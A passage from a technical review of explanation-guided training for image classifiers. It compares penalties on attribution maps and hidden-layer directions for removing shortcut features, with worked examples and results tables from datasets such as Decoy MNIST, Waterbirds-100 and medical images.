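so that with *B* = 2, an input at an angle of 60 degrees to *w* produces half the usual output. For any given image, a network of such units is equal to a single matrix *W*(*x*) multiplied by the image. The score of pixel *i* for class *c* is *W*(*x*)ᶜᵢ · *x*ᵢ, and the scores add up exactly to the output. These networks store each colour together with its complement, so a black pixel isn't zero in every channel. A guidance loss on this map has an exact quantity to work with, but the matrix itself depends on the whole image. Water in the background could score zero and still change the answer by altering the weights on the bird's pixels. The researcher also has to build or convert the network in this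 form.

### Contextual decomposition

Contextual decomposition computes the contribution of a group of pixels during the forward pass. Singh, Ha and Yu (2021), in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*, describe how it splits the activations of every layer into β, the part from the chosen group, and γ, the part from everything else. The two always add up to the actual activation. A layer with weights *W* and constant terms *b* multiplies both parts by *W* and divides *b* in proportion to their size:

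β ← *W*β + *b* · |*W*β| / (|*W*β| + |*W*γ|).

A ReLU unit applies its function to β alone and gives γ the remainder:

β ← ReLU(β), γ ← ReLU(β + γ) − ReLU(β).

The final β is the group's score. Computing it takes about as much work as a forward pass. The method also measures interactions, which Singh and colleagues define as the difference between the score of a combined group and the scores of its parts.

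For example, a unit that computes ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) detects an edge by responding when the first pixel is brighter than the second. If *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 2, its output and both gradients are zero. Contextual decomposition gives *x*₁ a score of 1, *x*₂ a score of 0 and the pair a score of 0, so the interaction is −1. The negative interaction shows that one pixel cancels the other, which the gradient does not show. But the second pixel scores zero by itself even though it switches the unit off, so a penalty on that pixel alone would have no effect.

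Rieger and colleagues turned this method into a guidance loss called contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP). For groups of pixels *S*, the full loss is

L = −log *p* + λ Σ_S ‖β(*x*_S) − *e*_S‖₁,

where *e*_S is the score the group ought to have, 0 for a shortcut, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. A softmax first puts the scores on the scale of probabilities.

The main argument for CDEP over gradient penalties is that it needs no derivative of a derivative. Rieger and colleagues add that it saves memory and can skip the gradients of frozen layers during fine-tuning. Their measurements on a small digit-classification network only partly support this. The accuracies in the table are averages over 30 runs.

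| Training loss | Seconds per pass over the data | Memory | Decoy MNIST | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 4.7 | 0.027 GB | 60.1% | 0.2% |
| 2017 loss | 11.2 | 0.046 GB | 99.0% | 0.2% |
| Expected gradients | 17.8 | 0.046 GB | 97.8% | 10.0% |
| CDEP | 17.1 | 0.068 GB | 97.2% | 31.0% |

Training with the 2017 loss took 2.4 times as long as ordinary training, close to the factor of 2.6 that Etmann's count gives for four layers of weights. CDEP was even slower and used the most memory, but it has an advantage when most of a large network is frozen. On the skin images, memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to train with the 2017 loss in batches of 16, and they could not run expected gradients.

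### The coloured digits

All three penalties nearly solve Decoy MNIST, with only small differences between them. The last column of the table shows a harder test, in which the shortcut covers the same pixels as the core feature. Rieger and colleagues gave each digit class its own colour in training and inverted the colours in testing. Ordinary training scored 0.2%, far below the 10% expected from random guessing, so the network was relying almost entirely on colour.

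An object mask can't help here because hiding the colour also hides the digit. Rieger and colleagues instead relied on the fact that one pixel is enough to determine the colour, while a shape requires several pixels together. For each batch, they sampled single pixels from the places where digits usually appear and used CDEP to push their individual scores towards zero. The penalty did not apply to interactions between pixels, so the network could still learn shapes.

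Accuracy increased with λ, reaching 31.0%. Neither gradient-based penalty beat guessing, and expected gradients reached 10% only when the penalty was so strong that the network gave the same answer for every image. A gradient measures the effect of changing one pixel while the others stay fixed, so it mixes the pixel's own contribution with its contribution to a shape.

Still, 31% is a partial correction of an easy problem. Converting the images to greyscale would remove the shortcut completely, as Rieger and colleagues acknowledge. The score may be low because shape detectors also react to single pixels. The edge detector in the example above gives its first pixel a score of 1, so the penalty would weaken it along with any colour detector. The approach also depends on knowing that the shortcut is visible in one pixel and the core feature is not, so it could not separate a texture from a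 shape, since both need several pixels.

Singh and colleagues describe a method that might work for textures, although they present it as a way to explain networks and not as a training loss. It converts the image into another representation *s* = *T*(*x*), such as the strengths of its spatial frequencies, and treats the network as a function of *s*. Each attribution score then applies to a frequency, so a mask can cover a band of frequencies instead of a region of the image. This works only if the researcher can write down a reversible transformation that separates the shortcut from the core feature.

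### Penalising a direction in a hidden layer

Many shortcuts have no such formula. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes objects with a clear location, such as plasters and rulers, from slight shifts in colour or brightness caused by different scanners. A shortcut can also lie on top of the relevant tissue, or resemble a valid feature so closely that the network represents the two together. The paper mentions colour patterns in skin lesions, which a network may confuse with natural variation in skin tone.

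Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, moved the penalty from the pixels to a hidden layer. Their method, Right Reason ClArC, belongs to a family called Class Artifact Compensation. It assumes that adding the shortcut to an image moves the activations of the layer in a roughly constant direction *h*. Instead of a mask, the researcher supplies one label per image, stating whether the shortcut is present. The method estimates *h* from these labels and then fine-tunes the network with the guidance loss

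(∇ₐ*f*(*a*) · *h*)²,

where *a* is the vector of activations and ∇ₐ*f* is the derivative of the output with respect to them. The dot product measures how much the output would change if the activations moved slightly along *h*. The loss has the same form as the 2017 penalty, with a direction in place of the irrelevance mask. All layers up to the chosen one must stay frozen, because otherwise the network could represent the shortcut in a new direction that the penalty does not cover.

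With several classes, the loss has to combine their logits. A plain sum can miss the shortcut, because a feature that raises one logit by 3 and lowers another by 3 leaves the sum unchanged. Dreyer and colleagues therefore multiply each logit by +1 or −1 at random for every image before summing. If *g*ₖ is the sensitivity of logit *k* to the shortcut, the square of the signed sum of sensitivities is Σₖ *g*ₖ² on average over all choices of sign. In the example, this average is 18, while the square of the plain sum is zero.

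A researcher can also restrict the penalty to the logit of one class. In one experiment, photographs of tench, a kind of fish, had timestamps on them. Restricting the penalty to the tench logit taught the network to ignore timestamps when recognising tench but preserved its accuracy on digital clocks and other classes for which similar features are useful.

### Estimating the direction

Earlier work trained a linear classifier, such as a support vector machine, to separate activations with the shortcut from activations without it, and used its weights as *h*. These weights give the direction that best separates the two groups, which may not be the direction in which the shortcut moves the activations.

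For example, suppose one channel contains the shortcut plus some noise, and a second contains only the same noise. The best classifier for the shortcut subtracts the second channel from the first to cancel the noise, so its direction is (1, −1). But adding the shortcut to an image changes only the first channel, so the true direction is (1, 0). A network with equal weights on both channels has a gradient of (*w*, *w*), whose dot product with (1, −1) is zero. The penalty would therefore be zero, even though the network still responds to the shortcut with weight *w*.

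Dreyer and colleagues instead use the covariance between activations and labels,

*h* = Σ (*a* − ā)(*t* − t̄),

where *t* is 1 if the shortcut is present and 0 if not, and ā and t̄ are averages. In the example, this gives the correct direction as long as the noise is unrelated to the label. To test the estimate on real networks, they added the shortcut to images and recorded how the activations moved. For the VGG-16 network, the cosine between the average movement and *h* was above 0.9 with the covariance and below 0.6 with the directions from classifiers and regressions. Corrections based on the covariance also gave the highest accuracy on images with the shortcut.

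The images used to estimate *h* should all come from one class, because otherwise *h* mixes the shortcut with the core features that distinguish the classes. At least one class must therefore include images both with and without the shortcut, which a pixel mask does not require. The benign skin photographs meet this requirement, but the coloured digits and Waterbirds-100 do not, because every image in a class has the same colour or the same kind of background.

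The choice of layer also matters. Dreyer and colleagues used the last convolutional layer throughout and left open which layer is best. Pahde and colleagues later found that directions from late layers, but not early ones, could identify X-rays with a pacemaker. Middle layers were better for locating a timestamp within the image, and earlier layers for locating the dark circle that a microscope leaves around a lesion. Choosing a late layer also limits what fine-tuning can repair. In a ResNet-18, little more than a linear classifier follows the last convolutional layer, so the correction can reweight existing features but cannot add a core feature that the frozen layers never learned.

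### Comparison with the pixel penalty

Dreyer and colleagues tested the method on four shortcuts. For a bone age estimation task, they brightened some hand X-rays from one age group. They hid a text message in the lowest bits of the pixel values of melanoma photographs, where a person can hardly detect it. They added a timestamp to half of the tench images in ImageNet. The fourth shortcut was already present in CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which people with visible collars are less often blond.

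For each shortcut, they fine-tuned a VGG-16, a ResNet-18 and an EfficientNet-B0 for ten passes over the data. The table gives the three networks' average accuracy on test images with the shortcut, with accuracy on the clean test set in brackets. For the first three shortcuts, every image in the shortcut test set contains the shortcut, regardless of the image's class.

| Shortcut | Cross-entropy alone | 2017 pixel penalty | Direction penalty |
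|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 46.8% (77.4%) | 49.1% (77.2%) | 74.1% (75.8%) |
| Hidden message | 51.5% (80.7%) | 57.5% (79.5%) | 67.9% (77.2%) |
| Timestamp | 49.9% (69.8%) | 55.9% (69.6%) | 65.8% (69.6%) |
| Collar | 66.5% (95.7%) | 80.5% (94.9%) | 81.8% (93.8%) |

The comparison in the first two rows is uneven because brightness and the hidden message affect the whole image. The irrelevance mask therefore covered every pixel, and the 2017 loss penalised all gradients alike. As expected, these rows show that a pixel penalty is unsuitable for such shortcuts. For the collars, where a mask is possible, the two penalties performed about equally well, given standard errors of 1.6 to 2.8 points for single networks.

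The timestamp is the most informative case because a mask can cover it exactly, yet the direction penalty recovered almost three times as much accuracy as the pixel penalty. In VGG-16, the timestamp's share of the total LRP relevance fell from 19.6% to 6.8% with the pixel penalty and to 8.7% with the direction penalty. But accuracy on stamped images was 49.6% with the pixel penalty and 62.6% with the direction penalty, so the network with less relevance on the timestamp depended on it more.

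The direction penalty also added less training time than the pixel penalty, because its gradient stops at the chosen layer. For VGG-16, the direction penalty added about 20% and the pixel penalty 73%. The gap was much larger for EfficientNet-B0 on the skin images, where one pass over the data took 105 seconds with cross-entropy alone, 108 with the direction penalty and 1,383 with the pixel penalty.

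Choosing λ is still difficult. On the bone-age task, the best values ranged from 10⁸ for VGG-16 to 5 × 10¹¹ for EfficientNet-B0. As λ increased, accuracy on images with the shortcut rose and then fell.

### Directions that carry useful information

One reason for such a fall is that the direction *h* may also encode something the network needs. Suppose the network above the chosen layer is linear with weights *g*, and a core feature has direction *c*. Both *c* and *h* are unit vectors, and the cosine of the angle between them is ρ. A penalty strong enough to force *g* · *h* = 0 leaves only the part of *c* perpendicular to *h*, which has length √(1 − ρ²). The network can then use 95% of the core feature's signal when ρ is 0.3, 80% when it is 0.6 and 44% when it is 0.9.

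Real networks do mix the two. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) examined a direction for light reflections in skin photographs. Clean images with pale skin or white patches also had high values along this direction, and such patches may help with diagnosis.

Bareeva and colleagues experimented with Projective ClArC, a relative of the direction penalty that leaves the weights unchanged. Whenever the network classifies an image, the method moves the activations along *h* to the average value of clean images. Suppressing reflections, plasters and skin markings in this way reduced accuracy on clean photographs from 83.3% to 61.0% for a ResNet-18 and from 85.3% to 51.5% for an EfficientNet-B0. Accuracy recovered to 83.0% and 84.4%, respectively, when they applied the correction only if the network had predicted a class linked to the shortcut and a detector had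 found the shortcut in the image.

The restriction also made the correction less effective. On photographs with an inserted reflection, a VGG-16 scored 20.1% before correction, 56.8% when the correction was applied to every image and 27.4% when it was applied selectively. The detector probably missed many of the reflections.

Fine-tuning with a penalty reduces clean accuracy less than projection does, because training on the classification loss can strengthen other features to compensate. In the experiment with the hidden message, projection lowered the clean accuracy of EfficientNet-B0 from 84.2% to 19.7%, and the direction penalty lowered it to 78.7%. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* also reports unacceptable clean accuracy after projection. A drop of five or six points is still substantial, though, and Dreyer and colleagues expect some drop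 wherever the shortcut and valid features overlap.

### Later tests and successors

The method's developers ran these comparisons themselves. Delzer and Bender (2026) tested the method independently, under harder conditions, in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They limited most of their datasets to 800 training images. In the versions in the first four rows below, the shortcut matched the class in 98% of the images, which left eight exceptions per class. The fifth dataset, of ovarian follicles, is larger and has a natural correlation between size and stage of growth. On each dataset, Delzer and Bender corrected a ResNet-18 using true labels for the shortcut.

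| Task and shortcut | Average-group accuracy, before and after | Worst-group accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | 51.1%, 79.6% | 1.8%, 53.6% |
| Smiling; opacity of a watermark | 51.3%, 68.7% | 7.3%, 32.6% |
| Blond hair; gender | 72.7%, 74.5% | 38.2%, 55.8% |
| Cancer in tissue; the hospital's colour cast | 55.3%, 81.3% | 9.2%, 68.7% |
| Stage of a follicle; its size | 72.5%, 79.8% | 48.1%, 66.7% |

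The colour cast affects the whole image, and the method handled it well here. But when only one class had a skewed mix of hospitals, average-group accuracy fell from 75.4% to 75.1%, although worst-group accuracy rose from 42.1% to 54.9%. Part of this inconsistency may come from the choice of layer, the way of estimating *h* and the value of λ, which all had to be tuned on validation sets with only two images from each rare group.

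Across all nine versions of the datasets, the direction penalty ranked second of five methods. The top-ranked method adds generated images to the training data. Bender co-invented that method, and in this test it had help from a second network, trained on balanced data, in place of a human expert.

Another weakness of the direction penalty is that it depends on correct labels, although labelling images one by one is less work than drawing masks. Delzer and Bender repeated the tests with labels from an automatic procedure that groups images by the similarity of their attribution maps. It produced no usable labels for four of the nine versions. On the follicles, correction with automatic labels reduced average-group accuracy to 68.8%, below the 72.5% of the uncorrected network.

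Pahde and colleagues propose a compromise in which a person helps correct the labels. They estimate *h* from a few known examples and rank the other images by their activation along it, and the person inspects those near the top. The new labels improve the estimate, and the cycle repeats. On skin photographs and chest X-rays, the ranking brought up rulers and pacemakers that earlier annotators had missed. They also extended the corrections to vision transformers and electrocardiograms.

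*Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) uses pairs of images that have the same content and differ only in the shortcut. In the last layer, feature *d* contributes *θ*ₖ_d · *z*_d to the logit of class *k*, where *z*_d is the feature's activation and *θ*ₖ_d its weight. The method compares these contributions within each pair and penalises the differences. The shortcut therefore doesn't have to shift every image's features in the same direction, and no class has to contain natural examples both with and without it. For the coloured digits, a pair would be a training image and a recoloured copy. Someone has to make the pairs, though, which is easy for the colour of a digit and much harder for the effect of a different scanner on an X-ray.

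## How the loss compares an attribution map with a mask

After a researcher chooses an attribution map, the guidance loss combines the map and the mask into a single number. Some formulas give the lowest loss when attribution covers the whole object, and others when it merely stays inside the object. In *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, Sukrut Rao and colleagues compared four formulas on the same networks and images.

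### Four formulas

Let *s*ᵢ be the attribution score of pixel *i* for a class present in the image, and let *s*ᵢ⁺ be its positive part, which is zero wherever the score is negative. Three of the formulas first rescale the map so that its largest value is 1. Let *r*ᵢ be *s*ᵢ⁺ divided by the largest positive score, and let *q*ᵢ be *s*ᵢ divided by the largest absolute score.

The L1 loss is the average distance between the rescaled map and the object mask over all *n* pixels:

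(1/*n*) Σᵢ |*M*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ|.

It reaches zero only if every pixel in the mask has the maximum score and no other pixel has any positive score.

Per-pixel cross-entropy averages over the *m* pixels inside the mask and ignores the rest:

−(1/*m*) Σᵢ *M*ᵢ log *r*ᵢ.

It grows without limit as the score of any pixel in the mask approaches zero.

RRR\* extends the 2017 gradient penalty to any attribution map. It adds up the squared scores on the pixels that the network should ignore:

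Σᵢ *A*ᵢ *q*ᵢ².

The Energy loss, which Rao and colleagues introduced, is the energy score with a minus sign, counting only positive attribution:

−Σᵢ *M*ᵢ *s*ᵢ⁺ / Σᵢ *s*ᵢ⁺.

The score had previously served only to evaluate attribution methods, but it is differentiable, so training can maximise it directly.

### A worked example

Suppose an image has four pixels, and the mask covers the first two. The table gives the four measures for different maps. A higher energy score is better, while the other three measures are losses, so lower is better.

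| Scores inside the mask | Scores outside | Energy score | L1 | Cross-entropy | RRR\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.056 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | infinite | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 2 |

In the second row, all the attribution has moved to one pixel of the object. The Energy loss and RRR\* are as low as they can be, because no attribution lies outside the mask. L1 is no lower than before, because the empty pixel in the mask now adds 0.25, as much as the fainter object pixel and the stray attribution added together in the first map. Cross-entropy is infinite. The Energy loss and RRR\* would be low for a network that recognises a bird by its beak, but the other two losses would push the network to spread its attribution over the wings and tail as well.

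In the last row, this form of cross-entropy gives a perfect score to a map that is equally bright everywhere, although half of the map's attribution lies on the background. The loss therefore does not directly penalize attribution to a shortcut outside the mask.

For the first map in the table, a small increase in either inside score raises the energy score by 0.2 times that amount, and a small decrease in either outside score raises it by 0.8 times that amount. The Energy loss has the same gradient at every pixel inside the mask, so it does not favour an even spread. Cross-entropy has its largest gradients at the pixels inside the mask with the lowest scores, even if they show a corner of background inside a rectangular box.

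All four measures stay the same if every score in the map is multiplied by the same positive number, so a classifier can't improve them by shrinking all its gradients together, as it could with the original 2017 loss. But a relative measure can also improve when the shortcut's scores don't change. If the score of 0.6 in the first map rose to 6, the energy score would rise from 0.80 to 0.97 and RRR\* would fall to 0.0006, although the outside scores would still be 0.1 each. This is partly a real improvement, because the shortcut is less likely to change the prediction when the core feature is stronger.

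L1, cross-entropy and the Energy loss also discard negative scores, so they share Grad-CAM's blindness to evidence against a class.

### Tests on everyday photographs

Rao and colleagues tested the losses on PASCAL VOC 2007 and MS COCO 2014, two collections of everyday photographs that can each show several kinds of object. The masks were rectangular boxes around the objects, which are much quicker to draw than outlines. Since computing a map for every class in an image would take several backward passes, each training step applied the loss to only one randomly chosen class per image.

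The main experiments used three kinds of ResNet-50, each with an attribution method suited to it. The standard network used the gradient multiplied by the input. A version without constant terms, called 𝒳-DNN, used integrated gradients, which it can compute exactly in a single backward pass. The third, a B-cos network, used its built-in explanations. Rao and colleagues also tested B-cos versions of DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, and of a small vision transformer. All the networks were pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on the new photographs before guidance began.

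A fair comparison needs more than one number per loss, because a high λ can improve the map but worsen classification. The study measured classification with the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted objects that are really there with the share of real objects that the network finds. For each combination of network, layer and loss, the researchers trained with three values of λ and evaluated every saved checkpoint on validation images. They kept each checkpoint that no other one beat on F1, energy score and IoU together. Plotting these Pareto-best models shows how much F1 falls under each loss for a given improvement in the map.

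The Energy loss gave the best trade-off between energy score and F1 on both datasets, for every type of network and at both the input and the last convolutional layer. L1 gave the best trade-off between IoU and F1, with few exceptions. Both results are to be expected, since the Energy loss optimises the energy score directly, and L1 favours maps that fill the box, which overlap well with it. Object outlines, which are available for some VOC images, allowed a more independent test because training had not used them. Within the boxes, the Energy loss placed a larger share of attribution on the object itself than L1 did.

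The results also depended on the type of network. With guidance at the input layer, the B-cos network reached an energy score of 71.7% at an F1 of 79.4%. The 𝒳-DNN's best energy score was 62.3%, at an F1 of 68.9%, and the standard network's was 55.8%, at an F1 of 69.0%. The standard network's pixel-level maps remained noisy. At the last convolutional layer, guidance improved the maps of all three networks.

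Some guided networks also classified better. One 𝒳-DNN gained 7.2 points of energy score and 1.4 points of F1, but more often F1 fell as the maps improved. The test photographs came from the same source as the training photographs, so background clues such as a rider above a bicycle were still useful, and guidance discouraged the network from using them.

### Few boxes, loose boxes and middle layers

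Drawing boxes is the method's main expense, so Rao and colleagues repeated the training with boxes on only 1% of the VOC training images, or 25 photographs. They raised λ about a hundredfold to maintain the guidance loss's weight relative to the classification loss. The energy score still rose by up to 23.0 points, with a 0.3-point drop in F1. IoU rose by at most 1.4 points, with a 2.5-point drop in F1. Results with boxes on 10% of the images were close to those with boxes on all of them.

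The Energy loss also tolerated loose boxes. Enlarging the training boxes by 10%, 25% or 50% hardly changed its results but made those of L1 steadily worse. This follows from the formulas, since L1 rewards the network for filling the extra margin with attribution, whereas the Energy loss only stops penalising attribution there.

This result concerns the quality of maps on ordinary photographs, and a loose box may do more harm when the margin contains a shortcut. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) offers some evidence from Waterbirds, although its method has no guidance loss and corrects a network while it classifies an image. The method needs a mask of the background. Worst-group accuracy was 85.4% with accurate masks, 80.9% with masks that extended well into the bird, and 76.4% with masks that left much of the background uncovered. A loose box around a bird also leaves background uncovered, so a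 slightly tight box may be safer than a loose one for removing shortcuts.

Guidance at the input layer is slow because computing the map requires a backward pass through the whole network. For the B-cos network, Rao and colleagues therefore applied the loss to maps from middle layers and then checked the maps at the input. Guiding one of the middle layers improved the input-level maps about as much as guiding the input layer did, and made training 1.7 times faster. Guiding a later layer made training up to twice as fast, with a similar energy score.

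### Results on Waterbirds-100

VOC and COCO are unsuitable for testing whether a better map removes a shortcut, because their test images contain the same background clues as their training images. To test this, Rao and colleagues used Waterbirds-100, where every training bird stands on its usual background. They drew boxes for 1% of the training images, about 48 photographs. They chose checkpoints using validation images that also had only usual backgrounds, so the selection used no information missing from the training set. The table gives average accuracies for the two groups absent from training and for the whole test set.

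| Network and guided layer | Guidance loss | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos | none | 37.2% | 43.4% | 68.7% |
| B-cos, input | L1 | 37.0% | 51.1% | 69.5% |
| B-cos, input | Energy | 40.4% | 56.1% | 71.2% |
| Standard | none | 39.6% | 53.7% | 70.8% |
| Standard, input | Energy | 42.4% | 47.9% | 71.2% |
| Standard, last convolutional | L1 | 57.1% | 55.4% | 77.8% |
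| Standard, last convolutional | Energy | 56.1% | 60.7% | 78.1% |

The paper's headline result is an increase in the B-cos network's worst-group accuracy from 43.4% to 56.1%. The paper uses "worst-group" to mean waterbirds on land, but accuracy was lower for landbirds on water, where it rose only from 37.2% to 40.4%. Guessing between the two classes would score 50%, so the network still followed the background more often than the bird in that group. On the two familiar combinations, it scored above 96%.

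The standard network did better when the loss acted on its last convolutional layer, and its accuracy on both unfamiliar groups rose above 50%. It still misclassified about four in ten birds on the wrong background, and the results varied by several points between runs. At the input layer, the Energy loss lowered the standard network's accuracy on waterbirds on land by almost six points, which fits the noisy pixel-level maps on VOC. The choice of layer mattered more here than the choice between L1 and Energy.

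Rao and colleagues also trained networks to name the background instead of the bird, with everything outside the box as the mask. For the B-cos network, the Energy loss raised overall accuracy from 80.1% to 83.6%. Guidance can therefore push a network towards either of two features that are equally predictive in training, but with this few boxes it did not fully switch the network to either one.

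### Later comparisons of loss functions

Newer work has added losses that combine pressure inside and outside the mask. Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization*, compared three of them on CUB-200-2011, a collection of bird photographs labelled by species. One was the Energy loss. The second was the Dice loss,

1 − 2 Σᵢ *Q*ᵢ*M*ᵢ / (Σᵢ *Q*ᵢ + Σᵢ *M*ᵢ),

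where *Q* is a class activation map squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. The third was a balanced cross-entropy, which rewards high scores inside the box and low scores outside it and gives the two regions equal total weight. This repairs the blind spot of the older per-pixel version.

The table shows averages over three training runs of a ResNet-50. Box overlap is how often a box drawn around the bright part of a map matches the true box, averaged over loose, medium and strict matching criteria.

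| Guidance loss | Accuracy | Energy score | Box overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 78.8% | 58.4% |
| Energy | 74.7% | 86.6% | 65.1% |
| Dice | 74.8% | 78.6% | 69.6% |
| Balanced cross-entropy | 73.7% | 83.7% | 76.9% |

The ranking again depends on the measure. The Energy loss concentrated attribution best. Balanced cross-entropy, which favours a filled box, gave by far the best overlap but lowered accuracy by about one point. The size of that drop depends on λ: in single runs with a quarter of the selected λ, balanced cross-entropy kept accuracy at 74.8% and still reached 71.0% overlap. On two sets of chest X-rays, the maps improved much more than on the birds, and the differences in AUC were too small to separate the losses.

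Liang and colleagues also applied the Energy loss to a gate, a learned map that multiplies the features before classification. As a control, they trained a version in which each photograph had the box from a different photograph. The energy score of the network's Grad-CAM maps rose from 79.0% to 86.2% with the right boxes and to 85.5% with the wrong ones. Box overlap rose from 58.8% to 66.7% with the right boxes but only to 60.8% with the wrong ones. Most of the gain in energy score therefore required no information about where the bird was in a particular photograph. Birds tend to be large and near the centre, so a general preference for the centre is probably enough to produce it. Part of the 23-point gain from 25 boxes on VOC could have the same cause, since that experiment had no comparable control.

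When an image has several labels, attribution for one disease should not count as correct because it falls inside a box for another. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Learning from the Right Regions*, computed a separate Grad-CAM map for every disease present in a chest X-ray and compared it only with the boxes for that disease. Their loss is the share of strong attribution (at least half of the map's maximum) that falls outside those boxes. They average it within each disease before averaging across diseases, so that common findings do not dominate.

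Across four networks and 14 kinds of abnormality, the energy score rose from 5–14% to 40–63%. Most of the increase appeared at the smallest λ tested, 0.1. F1 changed by between −1.4 and +3.7 points, and each figure comes from a single run. The test images came from the same collection as the training images, so the experiment does not show whether the loss would improve performance if a shortcut changed.

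A Grad-CAM loss also requires choosing a number to differentiate. For a network with two outputs, this could be the difference between the logits, *d* = *z*₁ − *z*₀, or between the probabilities, and either difference can be left as it is, squared, or replaced by its absolute value. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, tried these six options and the disease logit alone on seven diseases with four values of λ. Accuracy hardly differed between them. The squared logit difference gave the most consistent maps, which they attribute partly to squaring amplifying deviations.

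That explanation is doubtful, because the loss rescales every map to run from 0 to 1. The gradient of *d*² is the gradient of *d* multiplied by 2*d*, and the difference in probabilities is tanh(*d*/2), whose gradient is also a multiple of the gradient of *d*. Rescaling removes these multiplying factors, so all six options produce the same map on every image the network correctly classifies as diseased. The measured differences must come from misclassified images, from rounding when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, or from chance, since the study trained each combination once. The disease logit alone gives a different map, and it performed poorly.

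Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, changed the mask instead of the formula. They trained a second network to draw soft masks, with values between 0 and 1, and used cross-entropy to match the classifier's Grad-CAM map to them. In a preliminary test, they obscured everything outside the mask and found that classifiers were more accurate with the learned masks than with masks from a general-purpose segmentation program. The second network learns to select regions that make the classifier confident in the correct label. Shortcut features also make it confident, so on data like Waterbirds-100 the learned mask could include the water. These masks may improve guidance in general, but they are a poor substitute for a person who knows which feature is the shortcut.

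In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) ran the most direct recent test of whether the loss formula matters for removing shortcuts. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background that matched the class, or a colour cast over the whole image. One guidance loss penalised attribution outside the clothing, and another aligned the whole map with the object mask. These correspond to the worked example's two aims of keeping the background dark and lighting up the object.

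Both losses moved attribution onto the clothing, by up to 14 points on average. On test images where the shortcut no longer matched the class, average accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points, even though Dembinsky and colleagues had chosen λ using accuracy on those same images. The accuracy gains were small and inconsistent for both losses, so replacing one formula with the other would not have solved the problem.

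## Networks that satisfy the penalty and still use the shortcut

In the clothing experiments, two guidance losses moved attribution onto the object, but accuracy hardly changed. This is partly because a gradient only measures how the network's output responds to a very small change in a pixel of a given image. A network that relies on a shortcut responds to a large change, such as removing a patch or changing the shade of a grey square, and its output can change sharply between training images even if the gradient is zero at each of them.

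Suppose a shortcut pixel *s* is always 0 or 1 in the data, and the network's output is

f(*s*) = sigmoid(10(*s* − 0.5)), with sigmoid(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*).

The output is 0.007 at *s* = 0 and 0.993 at *s* = 1, so switching the pixel changes it by 0.99. The gradient, 10 · f(*s*) · (1 − f(*s*)), is only 0.07 at both values. If training raises the slope inside the sigmoid from 10 to 20, the gradient falls to 0.0009 and its square shrinks about 5,000-fold. The penalty almost vanishes, but the output depends slightly more on the pixel, since switching it now changes the output by 0.9999.

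The 2017 loss catches this particular case, because it differentiates log-probabilities, which keep a steep slope where the probability levels off. But the same curve can sit in a hidden layer, where that choice makes no difference. Two ReLU units are enough:

h(*s*) = max(0, 10(*s* − 0.45)) − max(0, 10(*s* − 0.55)).

This function is 0 whenever *s* is below 0.45 and 1 whenever *s* is above 0.55. Its gradient at *s* = 0 and *s* = 1 is exactly zero, so a penalty on the input gradient is zero at every training image, whether the penalty uses probabilities, log-probabilities or logits. The network can still base its whole answer on *h*. On Decoy MNIST, a staircase function with one flat step for each of the ten shades of grey would have the same effect.

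Integrated gradients would detect the dependence if the path ran from 0 to 1, because they add up the slope along that path. In practice, penalizing them did not help much. On the harder Decoy MNIST, where the decoy fills half the image, Heo and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 26.7% with a penalty on integrated gradients, compared with 15.1% for ordinary training and 72.5% for the 2017 loss.

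### The role of smoothness

Gradient descent may not find such a solution, even though one exists. Heo and colleagues tested this by training a small network to classify points in a plane, with the vertical coordinate as the shortcut. Without weight decay, the 2017 loss produced a decision boundary that ran vertically near each training point, which kept the penalty low, but curved elsewhere. Moving a point up or down could therefore still change its class. With strong weight decay, the boundary straightened.

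They also derived the effect for a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which a length scale sets how quickly the function can vary along each input. They required the derivative with respect to the shortcut to be zero at every training point, then moved the shortcut by a distance δ. The resulting change in the function has a lower bound proportional to δ and to the average of 1/(length scale)². The change is therefore small only if the length scale is long, meaning the function is smooth. A neural network has no separate length scale for each input that could make it smooth along the shortcut alone, and weight decay also smooths the function along the core features.

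For a ReLU network with two layers of weights, their analysis relates the possible change to the sum of the squared weights, which weight decay penalises. The function h is consistent with this, because a steep step needs large weights. This is probably why Ghitu and colleagues found the 2017 loss so sensitive to its weight decay setting.

An experiment on photographs of plant leaves shows the difference between small and large changes to the background. The task is to tell healthy leaves from infected ones, and ordinary networks use the nutrient solution behind the leaf as a shortcut. Heo and colleagues added random noise of increasing strength to the backgrounds of the test images and measured worst-group accuracy, with the two classes as the groups.

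| Training loss | Noise 1 | Noise 10 | Noise 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 43.5% | 38.1% | 22.0% |
| 2017 loss | 66.1% | 53.4% | 34.8% |
| 2017 loss plus training on altered backgrounds | 67.2% | 60.6% | 50.8% |

The 2017 loss did about as well as the combined method with weak noise but 16 points worse with the strongest noise. This gap would be expected of a penalty that controls the slope only at the training images.

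### Training on altered pixels

The method in the last row, also from Heo and colleagues, changes the irrelevant pixels during training and requires the network to keep giving the right answer. It needs no attribution map. For one image, the loss is

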